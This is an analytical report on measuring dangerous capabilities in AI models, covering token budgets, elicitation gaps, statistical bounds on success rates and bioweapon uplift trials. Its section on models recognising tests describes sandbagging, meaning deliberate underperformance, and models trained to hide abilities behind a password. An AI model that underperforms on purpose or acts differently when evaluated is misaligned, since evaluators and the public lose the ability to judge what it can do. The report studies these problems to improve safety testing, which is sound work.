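The two large averages combine widely different results across models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The gains in software engineering are small partly because the budgets were already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this and related work, reports an increase of about 25% on the two software tests between 1 million and 10 million tokens. HealthBench's usual budget, by contrast, is tiny, yet raising it made almost no difference.

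Cyber tasks are the only ones here that test a dangerous capability directly, and models solve more of them with very large token budgets. In capture-the-flag tasks, an agent has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden string of text. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, based on joint work with the security company Irregular, found that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average run at the higher limit cost around $10, and none cost more than $60. A criminal group could easily afford this, so a test with a lower limit would miss abilities that such a group could use. AISI cautions that it had enough runs to detect the effect but too few to estimate the success rates precisely.

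As token budgets shrink, agents first fail the longest tasks they could otherwise complete, because tasks that take a skilled person longer also take an agent more tokens. AISI estimates that The Last Ones, its simulated attack on a company network, would take an expert about 20 hours. No model in these tests completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI also estimates each model's time horizon, which here means the length of cyber task, measured in human working time, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from about 2 hours to 14.

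Newer models gained more than older ones, so the same cap can hide more of a new model's ability than of its predecessor's. The trend in time horizons over the past year was about 60% steeper at the higher budget. AISI still uses the 2.5-million-token cap in its tracking because, without it, models succeed too often for the test to produce a time horizon. The capped results allow comparisons over time, but they understate what an attacker could do.

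Extra computation does not always raise a model's score. On *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test of organising scattered information, GPT-5.6 Terra used 12% more tokens at a higher reasoning setting, and its score changed by −1.0 points, with a 95% interval from −3.0 to +0.7. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found diminishing returns and an eventual plateau for models from every release period it examined.

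A tester can also spend the budget on more attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that succeeds at a task 5% of the time would have a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Real gains are often smaller, because some tasks are beyond the model however often it tries. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that shared the same total budget. Using ten attempts raised the share of tasks solved from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam but only from 62.5% to 65.3% on FrontierMath, where some of the newest models did better with a single long attempt. joelbkr argues in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* that separate attempts can keep adding successes after one long attempt has stopped improving. A plateau may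 therefore reflect a limit of the scaffold rather than the model.

These gains are useful to an attacker only if someone can recognise the successful attempt. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting answers added 25.2 points when the model learned whether each one was correct, and 9.3 when it did not. Even the second figure overstates the usable gain, because McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any submission was right. When they counted only the first or last submission, scores fell on most tests. Similarly, in *InfoOrgBench*, choosing the best of three runs with the answer key added 4.5 points, but combining the runs by majority vote added only 0.5.

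The right number of attempts depends on the threat. A hacker can run an exploit and see whether it works. Someone planning a biological attack would usually need slow, dangerous laboratory work to find out which of ten suggestions was correct, so a best-of-ten score could overstate how much the model would help them.

### How several shortfalls combine

A test can have a weak prompt, too few tools and a small budget at once. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) illustrates how the resulting losses could multiply. If a test has nine design choices and each preserves 95% of a model's performance, together they preserve 0.95⁹, or 63%. If each preserves 90%, together they preserve 39%.

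The main example starts from Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified and multiplies it by a fraction for each way a test might fall short of the best available setup. The fractions include 0.90 for leaving out reasoning, 0.88 for using a cheaper model, 0.69 for missing tools and 0.53 for a weak scaffold. With the remaining factors, the product is about 0.12, so the test would capture only 12% of what the best system can do.

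The figure of 0.12 is an illustration, not a measurement. Gringras and Salahshoor note that multiplying the fractions is a simplification because it treats them as independent, when a strength in one area can make up for a weakness in another. For example, a model that reasons well may need less help from its scaffold. The four fractions also come from comparisons in which the model changed. The scaffold fraction compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so some of the loss attributed to the scaffold probably comes from using a weaker model.

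The rest of their study is an audit of 18,574 academic papers, mainly in medicine, coding, law, education and scientific reasoning. The median paper tested a model that trailed the best one available at the time by about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 on an index of general capability. The shortfall was only a third as large among the 746 papers that gave their test dates and used a model with a score on the index. Of the full-text papers on reasoning models, 21.2% stated whether reasoning was switched on.

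None of this measures how well companies test for dangerous capabilities. A company that tests its own newest model before release avoids the delay that accounts for much of the problem in academic papers, but it can still use a poor prompt and a small budget. The sources that Gringras and Salahshoor review include no comparable audit of company tests.

### When a model may recognise the test

The shortfalls described so far can occur even when the model is trying to do well. A model that can tell it is being evaluated might also refuse more often or act more cautiously than it would for a real user. It might even underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

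OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra distinguishes metagaming, which is reasoning about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored, from oversight gaming, which is acting on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the result was supposed to mean. OpenAI measures both from the chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. Six days after publication, OpenAI revised the card to stress that it was measuring only metagaming that the model puts into words. It also added that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable, partly because of evaluation awareness.

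According to the news site Forkast, the testing organisation Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. A model can also recognise a test without writing that it has, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers measuring this unspoken awareness an open problem. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the card, argues that this much awareness makes Astra's good alignment results hard to trust.

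OpenAI disclosed in its safety overview that Astra can sandbag undetected when told to, which is a more direct problem for capability scores. OpenAI has not reported that Astra sandbags unprompted, but the result means that a clean chain of thought is weak evidence that the model was trying.

A failed test can be much weaker evidence that a model lacks a skill if the model might have held back, as an invented example shows. Suppose a company thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack a dangerous skill, and that its test gives the right result 95% of the time for models that try. If the model is sure to try, failing the test lowers the probability that it has the skill from 50% to 5%. If there is a 20% chance that a model with the skill would hold back, the same failure lowers the probability only to 20%. Failing three independent tests would lower it to below 0.1% in the first case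 but only to 19% in the second, because a model that holds back can do so every time. In both cases, a pass is still good evidence of the skill, provided the model didn't cheat.

Evaluators can try to recover a skill that a model is hiding. *The Elicitation Game* tested ways to do this on models that researchers had trained to hide abilities unless the prompt contained a password. Because the researchers knew what the models could do, they could check which methods worked. Better prompts recovered the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered it from the models in which the researchers had hidden it most thoroughly, so a company that relied on prompting could have concluded that those models lacked the ability. Models that learn to hide abilities on their own might be easier or harder to unlock than these.

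### Ways to express the gap

The simplest way to allow for a gap between a model's test score and its actual ability is a safety margin. The evaluator adds an amount to the measured score, or lowers the threshold by that amount, as some safety frameworks do. METR ran its GPT-4 experiment to find out how large the margin should be. An evaluator who uses a margin assumes that attackers and later developers will not exceed the measured score by more than that amount, and that gains measured on one model and set of tasks apply to another.

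METR's 8-point gain would be a poor margin. The two scores behind it, 30% and 38%, each had an uncertainty of 6 points, so if their errors were independent, the 95% interval for the gain would run from about zero to 16 points. A cautious evaluator would use the upper end, but even 16 points might be too little for a newer agent with a much larger budget. METR wants evaluators to declare that they believe their margin is sufficient, and recommends checking this later by having another team try to beat the score.

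AISI recommends plotting success against the token budget and treating the final score as a lower bound if the curve is still rising. In its cyber tests, each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could put it over a capability threshold. That is about 5 points per doubling, so the model would reach around 35% at 100 million tokens if the pattern held.

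Extrapolating beyond the end of the curve assumes that the pattern holds, and AISI considers it an open question whether low-compute runs can predict the results of high-compute ones. It is also hard to tell whether a curve has flattened. McFadyen and colleagues count a curve as nearly flat if it gains less than 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens, or about 0.3 points over the last doubling. On a test with 100 tasks and five attempts at each, two additional successes in that last doubling would be enough to count as continued growth. The curve also shows only the effect of using more tokens, so it can be flat for a model that would do much better with another scaffold or without its refusals.

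Forecasting is an attempt to account for improvements that nobody has made yet. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Eli and Joel propose estimating future gains from tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning. To compare very different techniques on one scale, they express each gain as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement. The method depends on the assumptions that past techniques are a guide to future ones and that a gain in general performance carries over to the dangerous skill. Eli and Joel describe their work as incomplete and partly guesswork. Even so, once a model's weights are public, its developer can't withdraw it when someone discovers a better technique, and forecasting is the only one of these methods that directly addresses that problem.

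The remaining method is to derive a bound from a fine-tuned model. The developer fine-tunes the model as an attacker might and reports the resulting score, rather than estimating how much an attacker could add. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They also tried having several copies of the model vote on answers, which did not help on the one biology evaluation where they reported it. The fine-tuned model scored below o3 on nearly every biology test, and OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High threshold. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concludes that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High capability in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity.

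This is stronger evidence than a test of the released model, but "worst case" overstates it. One team's best score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. It becomes an upper bound on the risk only if no realistic attacker would do better. METR's review covered part of that assumption. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine, including extra training data on protocols. But OpenAI limited the review to suggestions it could carry out in 14 business days, and METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish. The definition of the attacker also excluded some possibilities, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and releases the result for others to build on.

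Readers also need to know how far the bound is from the threshold. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but did not disclose them. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the other downloadable models they compared with gpt-oss, so those models' scores understate what an attacker could get from them. As a result, gpt-oss may add less to the existing danger than the comparison suggests.

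An evaluator can combine these methods, for instance by plotting a budget curve for the fine-tuned model and then adding a margin for untried techniques. METR asked OpenAI for such curves in biology and cybersecurity, and OpenAI published them for one evaluation.

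## What would it take to show that a dangerous capability is absent?

If a model breaks into a test network once, testers know that it can, but 20 failures show only that it doesn't succeed very often in their setup. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) therefore treats a success as a lower bound on what a model can do. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, points out in its textbook that a model can pass numerous safety tests and still not be safe.

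Evaluators need to check even successful runs. In Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the model solved 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges, two of them through shortcuts the designers had not intended. Google's experts read the transcripts, concluded that the model could probably have solved both in the intended way, and counted them as solved.

Testers may also discount a single success. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers tested an older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved one of 12 hard challenges. They still judged that it could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities. With only 12 challenges, that result is consistent with a true success rate as high as 34%. Enough failures can show that a success rate is below a stated limit, though no number of them can show that it is zero.

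### The bound after a run of failures

Let p be the probability that a model succeeds on one attempt, and p0 the limit that p must stay below. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi (2026), in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, use a one-sided test. The tester assumes that p is at least p0, and rejects this assumption only if it would make so few successes improbable. The usual cut-off is a probability of 5%. The burden of proof is therefore on whoever claims that the capability is absent.

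The test is exact, meaning that it uses the binomial probabilities themselves instead of the normal curve. If the model succeeds k times in n independent attempts, the tester can conclude that p is below p0 when

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) p0^i (1 − p0)^(n − i) ≤ 0.05,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i attempts out of n.

With no successes, only the first term remains. A model with success rate p fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest rate that the failures leave open:

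p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a model fails all n independent attempts at a task, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). At any higher rate, the model would have had a more than 95% chance of succeeding at least once. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the same bound for small drug trials in which no patient has a particular side effect. For more than about 30 attempts, the bound is close to 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three.

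| Failures in a row | Highest success rate still open |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Whether 20 failures are enough depends on the highest success rate that would be acceptable. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for checking automated evaluators, includes a trial on 20 components that had no real fault signal. The evaluator raised no false alarms, but a false-alarm rate as high as 13.9% could not be ruled out. The result passed because the researchers had set a tolerance of 20% in advance, and it would have failed with a tolerance of 10%.

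*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this arithmetic to eight public test suites with between 250 and 2,100 prompts. Most measure how often a model produces harmful output rather than what it can do, but the calculation is the same. Seven have the 299 prompts needed to rule out a 1% rate, but none has enough to rule out 0.1%. A model with a 0.1% rate would produce no harmful output on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, 59% of the time.

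The 5% in the formula is the probability of a clean result if the rate were exactly at the limit, not the probability that the rate is above the limit. That second probability also depends on what the evaluator had reason to believe before the test. Kaur calculates that after 520 clean prompts, the odds that a model's rate is 1% rather than 0.5% fall by a factor of about 14, but the odds that it is 0.1% rather than 0.05% fall by only about a quarter. Clean results therefore become less informative as the behaviour gets rarer, and the rarest behaviours may include the most catastrophic ones.

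### How low the limit should be

A model with a 1% success rate has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. The highest acceptable success rate therefore has to depend on how many attempts an attacker could make. To keep the chance of any success in 100 attempts below 5%, the rate per attempt must be below about 0.05%. Showing that takes about 5,840 test runs without a success, or 58 for every attempt the attacker can make. For a cyber task at $10 a run, roughly what AISI paid in its high-budget tests, this would cost about $58,000, which a large AI company could afford. The acceptable rate could be higher for a biological attack in which each attempt takes months of laboratory work, because the attacker could make only a few attempts.

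The standard of proof is also a choice, and Kaur derives it from how bad each error would be. Suppose an evaluator starts with even odds between a higher and a lower rate, and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The evaluator should then require a clean result to cut the odds of the higher rate by a factor of 100. Meeting that standard takes 915 prompts to distinguish a 1% rate from 0.5%, and 9,204 to distinguish 0.1% from 0.05%.

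### Power, early stopping and multiple capabilities

The power of a test for absence is the probability that it will clear a model whose true rate is below the limit. Twenty attempts have no power against a limit of 10%, because even zero successes would not rule out rates up to 13.9%. A test with 299 attempts can clear a model at a limit of 1%, but only if none of them succeeds. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would pass that test only 74% of the time. Allowing one success requires 473 attempts, and the same model would then pass 92% of the time.

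Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive power curves, which plot this probability against the true rate. They applied their methods to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations reporting the absence of a capability were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. Their finding depends on how they translated those claims into rates. If a policy requires only that a model give no "significant" help, a critic has to choose p0, and a company could reply that it meant a higher value.

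The sequential probability ratio test can reach the same conclusion with fewer attempts. After every attempt, the tester updates a ratio that compares how well the limit p0 and a lower, acceptable rate p1 explain the results so far. Each failure multiplies the ratio in favour of p1 by (1 − p1)/(1 − p0), and each success multiplies it by p1/p0. The tester stops when the ratio is high enough to clear the model or low enough to give up on clearing it.

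For example, suppose p0 is 1% and p1 is 0.1%. Each failed attempt raises the ratio by about 0.9%, and each success cuts it to a tenth. A tester who accepts a 5% risk of clearing a model with a 1% success rate, and a 10% risk of not clearing one with a 0.1% rate, can stop when the ratio reaches 18. That takes 320 failed attempts in a row, whereas a test of fixed size needs 473 attempts to keep both risks within those levels. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi put the average saving at up to 40% when the capability is absent.

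The tester has to choose the stopping rule before the test begins. Suppose a team plans 299 attempts, sees one success, and then extends the test to 473 attempts in the hope of seeing no more. A model exactly at the 1% limit would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, and further extensions would raise that rate again.

Testing many capabilities also creates more chances to be wrong. If a company ran ten independent tests and all ten rates were exactly at their limits, it would have a 40% chance of clearing at least one by mistake. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi adapt two standard corrections for this problem. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of capabilities, m, so the bound after n failures becomes 1 − (0.05/m)^(1/n). With ten capabilities, ruling out a 1% rate takes 528 straight failures on each instead of 299. The Simes correction ranks the results from strongest to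 weakest and uses a threshold of 0.05/m for the strongest, twice that for the second, and so on. It is less strict when several results are strong, but it isn't valid for every pattern of dependence between the tests.

A company needs to correct for multiple tests if it relaxes safeguards separately for each capability it clears. The correction is unnecessary if the company releases a model only when it passes the tests for every capability, because a model with even one rate at its limit would pass them all at most 5% of the time.

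### Where the assumptions fail

All of these calculations assume independent attempts. Suppose a model can always solve 5% of tasks of a certain kind and can never solve the rest. A tester picks 20 of these tasks at random and tries each one 15 times. If all 300 attempts fail, the formula would seem to rule out a success rate of 1%. But there is a 36% chance that the sample includes none of the tasks the model can solve, so a model with an average success rate of 5% could easily produce this result. The tester has only 20 independent results, which rule out only success rates above 13.9%.

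Attempts that are more weakly related still provide less evidence than the same number of independent attempts, though the loss is smaller. Kaur gives a rough correction that divides the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is now the number of attempts in each related group and ρ is the correlation between them. With groups of ten and a correlation of only 0.1, 299 attempts count as about 157 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1% to about 1.9%. Kaur counts a hundred messages from an expert red-teamer as one trial if each message is based on the last reply.

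The tasks also have to resemble the threat. The bound applies to tasks drawn from the same pool as the test, and nobody can draw a random sample of future attacks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* gives the example of an amateur building a bioweapon with AI help. Testers can't observe that, so they might ask the model multiple-choice questions about synthesising a pathogen. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, study when a limited set of tests can support a claim about a whole family of tasks. If the tasks come from several environments, the number of tests required depends on how much the environments differ. Their approach can help only once someone has defined the family, which is hard to do for a new kind of attack.

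Kaur compared two benchmarks of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. By two measures of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. This shows that they don't represent ordinary use, though they may still resemble real attacks. There is no large public collection of attack traffic to compare them with, and Kaur thinks building one is more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks.

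The elicitation gap is the most serious problem, because p is the success rate in the tester's setup and an attacker may have a better setup. According to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, other researchers repeated some of Meta's cyber tests with better elicitation and raised the score from 5% to 100%. No confidence bound around the original 5% would have included 100%. *Safety Cases* (2024) therefore recommends that developers show a large safety margin when they argue that a system is safe because it lacks a dangerous capability.

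Medical researchers face a similar problem when a trial finds no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly the investigators looked as well as how many patients they studied. An AI evaluator can measure thoroughness with a positive control, a model known to have the capability. The evaluator runs the same procedure on it and reports how often the procedure brings the capability out. The password-locked models in *The Elicitation Game* are one possible control.

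In Kaur's illustration, a red-teaming campaign gets harmful output from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign finds nothing, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. Kaur estimates that a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to match this if it drew harmful output from dangerous models 0.1% of the time and from acceptable ones half as often. Improving the method can therefore take much less effort than adding prompts. But a control shows how well the procedure works on a model that does not hold back, and the model under test might be hiding what it can do.

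### The case for using the test anyway

Even if its assumptions rarely hold, the bound is still useful for checking claims. Related attempts and weak elicitation both make a clean result more likely than it should be, so correcting for them can only raise the bound. If the data could not support a claim even with independent attempts and perfect elicitation, they can't support it in practice. Readers can check this using only the number of attempts and successes. Drug regulators already require a similar calculation. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the rule of three as the required way to set an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that never appeared in a trial.

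The argument is weaker for the choice of tasks, which can bias the result either way. If the test tasks are easier than a real attack, failing them is stronger evidence than the bound alone. A count of successes also doesn't show how the model failed. A score of 0 out of 13 is more reassuring if every attempt stalled at the first step than if every attempt nearly finished.

In Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro, the model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, which took it past an early-warning threshold. Google then tested it on 13 new challenges that simulate complete attacks, and it solved none. Google wrote that these preliminary results "confirm" that the model is below the critical level for cyber capability. If the 13 challenges were a random sample of similar attacks, the model could still solve up to 21% of them. Google makes between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge, so the model's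 success rate could still be as high as 26% on a challenge with 10 attempts and 1.5% on one with 200. The attempts can't be pooled across all 13 challenges to get a much lower figure, because they are not independent.

"Confirm" is therefore too strong if the claim is that the model would rarely succeed at such attacks. But Google didn't state a rate, and its cybersecurity experts reviewed the results before deciding, so they may have had good reasons besides the number of failures. Google also kept its cyber safeguards in place because the model had passed the early-warning threshold. This made a mistaken verdict less dangerous than if the company had used the 13 failures to justify removing them.

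## How much can small trials with human participants establish?

A model that outscores expert virologists on written questions may still be of little use to a beginner who can't tell which of its answers are wrong. An uplift trial directly measures how much a model helps people with a task. Researchers usually give every volunteer the same task and randomly assign each one to use either the internet alone or the internet and a model.

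According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the term "uplift study" does not specify a study's design, the quantity to be estimated or the direction of the effect. Researchers can report the difference between the groups' average scores, the ratio of those averages, or the share of people in each group who score above a level considered worrying. The same data can look mild on one of these measures and alarming on another.

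Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, but any particular draw may put the best biologists in one of them. If individual scores in each group have a standard deviation of s, and each group has n people, the standard error of the difference between the group averages is

SE = s√(2/n).

With a standard deviation of 20 points and nine people in each group, the standard error of the difference is 9.4 points, so the 95% interval extends about 18 points either side of the measured difference. Halving that margin would take 36 people per group. Researchers can't pair the results, as they can for two models on the same test, because a person who has done a task with a model can't then start fresh on the same task without one.

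Grading adds more error. Participants usually write long plans, and specialists score them against a rubric that requires judgement. Under some rubrics, a participant who makes a mistake on an early step also loses the points for every later step, so a single mistake can lose them most of the marks.

### OpenAI's 2024 study of GPT-4

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 biologists who had PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students. Half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet, so each of the four conditions had 25 people. Everyone did five written research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, and spent 20 to 30 minutes per task. The experts used a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly. The students used the ordinary version, and some spent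 time trying to get around its refusals.

On a 10-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students with it scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. Completeness scores were 0.82 points higher for experts with GPT-4 and 0.41 points higher for students with it. None of these differences was statistically significant, meaning that chance could too easily have produced gaps this large even if GPT-4 had no effect.

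OpenAI's summary said that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, and that the uplift was "not large enough to be conclusive". The second phrase fits the evidence better. "At most" sets an upper limit, which should be supported by the top end of a confidence interval, but the summary does not give one. OpenAI acknowledged that with 100 participants it could detect only very large effects. With 25 people in each condition, a single comparison has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is at least 0.7 standard deviations.

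OpenAI then made the test stricter with a Bonferroni correction for multiple comparisons. It compared the groups on five measures, for five tasks and two kinds of participant. Correcting for all 50 combinations would lower the significance cut-off from 5% to 0.1% and raise the smallest effect the trial could reliably detect to about 1.2 standard deviations. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that the difference in accuracy would have been significant if it had looked only at total accuracy, without a correction.

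A good argument for the correction is that someone who chooses total accuracy after seeing all the results may be picking a lucky one. But total accuracy is also the obvious single summary of the trial. Bonferroni is also stricter than it needs to be, because the same people did all five tasks and the measures overlap, which makes the comparisons related. A trial can avoid this dispute by naming its main measure in advance, but OpenAI's account doesn't identify one.

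OpenAI's trial started from the assumption that GPT-4 gave no help, so the correction's stricter cut-off made it harder to conclude that it did. In a test for the absence of a capability, the same correction would make it harder to clear a model. OpenAI pointed out that standard methods mainly guard against false positives, while a missed danger could do far more harm. The results suggest that GPT-4 probably gave experts some help with these written tasks, but they give little indication of how much.

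### The ratio in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 trial

When the Future of Life Institute compared seven AI companies in 2025, it credited only Anthropic with an uplift trial on bioweapons. Anthropic had given groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only internet access, and the others also had a Claude model without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

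The control group averaged 25% ± 13%, the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63% ± 13%, and the group with the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42% ± 11%. Anthropic reported the uplift as ratios, 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for Sonnet 4. In its threat analysis, Anthropic treated a ratio of 2.8 or less as keeping risk acceptable and a ratio of 5 or more as creating significant additional risk.

The system card gives no interval for the ratios, but readers can estimate one. For a ratio of two independent averages, m₁ and m₂, the standard error of its logarithm is roughly

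√((SE₁/m₁)² + (SE₂/m₂)²).

The answer depends on what "±" means, which that section of the card doesn't define. The table gives the result for Opus 4 under three interpretations.

| Meaning of "± 13%" | Standard error of each average | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of individual scores, with nine people per group | 4.3 points | 1.8 to 3.6 |
| Half the width of a 95% interval | 6.6 points | 1.4 to 4.4 |
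| Standard error | 13 points | 0.8 to 7.6 |

All three intervals include 2.8, Anthropic's lower threshold, so the trial could not show that Opus 4 was below it, even though the measured ratio was. Anthropic did not publish an interval but reached a similar conclusion. It judged the result close enough to the threshold that it could not rule out the need for stronger safeguards, and applied them as a precaution.

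Most of the uncertainty comes from the control group. Its average is the smaller of the two and the denominator of the ratio, so an error of a few points changes the ratio a lot. If the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, the ratio would have been 2.8. One person in the group of nine scoring 22 or 23 points lower would have reduced the average by that much.

A harsh or lenient grader can change the ratio too. If a stricter rubric took 10 points off every score, the difference between the groups would still be 38 points, but the ratio would rise from 2.5 to 3.5. A rubric that added 10 points to every score would lower it to 2.1. Deloitte did update its rubric between rounds, and Anthropic restated the uplift from an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, as 1.53 under the new rubric.

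The control group's score also limits how high the ratio can go. Because that group averaged 25%, even perfect plans would have produced a ratio of only 4. A ratio of 5, the level that Anthropic considered a significant additional risk, is possible only if the control group averages 20% or less, so this trial could hardly have produced it.

The ratio also doesn't show how close each group came to success. A ratio of 2.5 could describe a rise from 2% to 5% or from 40% to 100%, which would have very different implications for safety. All the participants, with or without Claude, made at least one critical error. Anthropic cautioned that trials based on written plans are much weaker proxies for real attacks, which also require materials, practical skill and persistence.

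### Virology protocols with Claude Mythos Preview

In 2026, Anthropic gave PhD biologists with no background in bioweapons or defence 16 hours each to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology task. Graders used a 96-point rubric that included 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Anthropic also ran Claude Mythos Preview five times as an agent without a human partner.

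| Group | People or runs | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| People with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| People with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| People with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview as an agent | 5 | 4.0 |

Anthropic wrote that the people with Mythos Preview produced significantly better protocols than a control group of six who had only the internet, but said only that they did better "on average" than people with Opus 4.6. The text gives no intervals for either comparison. If the number of failures had a standard deviation of 2 within each group, the 95% interval for the 2.3-failure gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 would be 0.6 to 4.0. With a standard deviation of 3, it would be −0.2 to 4.8, which includes zero.

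The results for the two older models show how noisy such comparisons are. People with Opus 4.5 made fewer critical errors than people with the newer Opus 4.6. That could be due to chance, or to the Opus 4.5 groups having four days to use their 16 hours while the later groups had three.

The trial was large enough for the comparison Anthropic cared about most. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 critical failures notable. Even with a standard deviation of 3, the interval for the Mythos Preview group would run from 2.6 to 6.0, well above that threshold. A trial of a dozen people can answer a question when the result is this far from the threshold, at least for similar people working under the same time limit.

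Small trials can't establish how often an unusually capable user would succeed. None of the 12 participants produced a complete protocol, but by the formula for a run of failures, up to 22% of such people might produce one. In another trial, Anthropic had ten biologists use Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic scenario. Anthropic would have considered the result notable if graders had judged one plan both credible and substantially improved by the model, but no plan met both criteria. By the same formula, the success rate could still be as high as 26%.

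### Novices in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of novices doing hands-on laboratory work. Earlier trials had ten participants or fewer, or lasted only a short time. The nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone on five tasks that together model the making of a virus. One group of 76 had only the internet, and the other 77 participants also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

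The researchers had registered completion of all three core tasks as their main measure in advance. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

So few people finished that the trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but the rate in the internet group was 6.6%. At that rate, Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. A trial would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate itself.

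The lack of a significant effect therefore doesn't show that the models had no effect. The interval is compatible with models cutting novices' success rate to a quarter of what it would otherwise have been, or more than doubling it. To show that models give no worrying help, researchers would need the whole interval to lie below a stated limit, as in a test for absence. This trial could rule out a tripling of the success rate but not a doubling.

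Results on the cell culture task show how arbitrary the line between significant and not significant can be. Among all participants, 68.8% of those with models succeeded and 55.3% of those without, a ratio of 1.25 that just missed significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the ratio was almost the same, at 1.28, but it was significant (P = 0.025). The analysis of all participants is safer, because people may drop out for reasons connected with their group.

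Hong and colleagues also combined results from all five tasks in a Bayesian analysis, which estimated that the models would multiply success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability that the models helped at all was 85.5%. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the registered one. But people with models also got further through the work, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 monitored steps.

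A ratio exaggerates the range of possibilities when success is rare. As a difference, the main result is −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about −10 to +7. The upper limit sounds alarming when stated as 2.6 times as many successes, but modest when stated as 7 more per hundred novices. Which number matters more depends on how many people might try.

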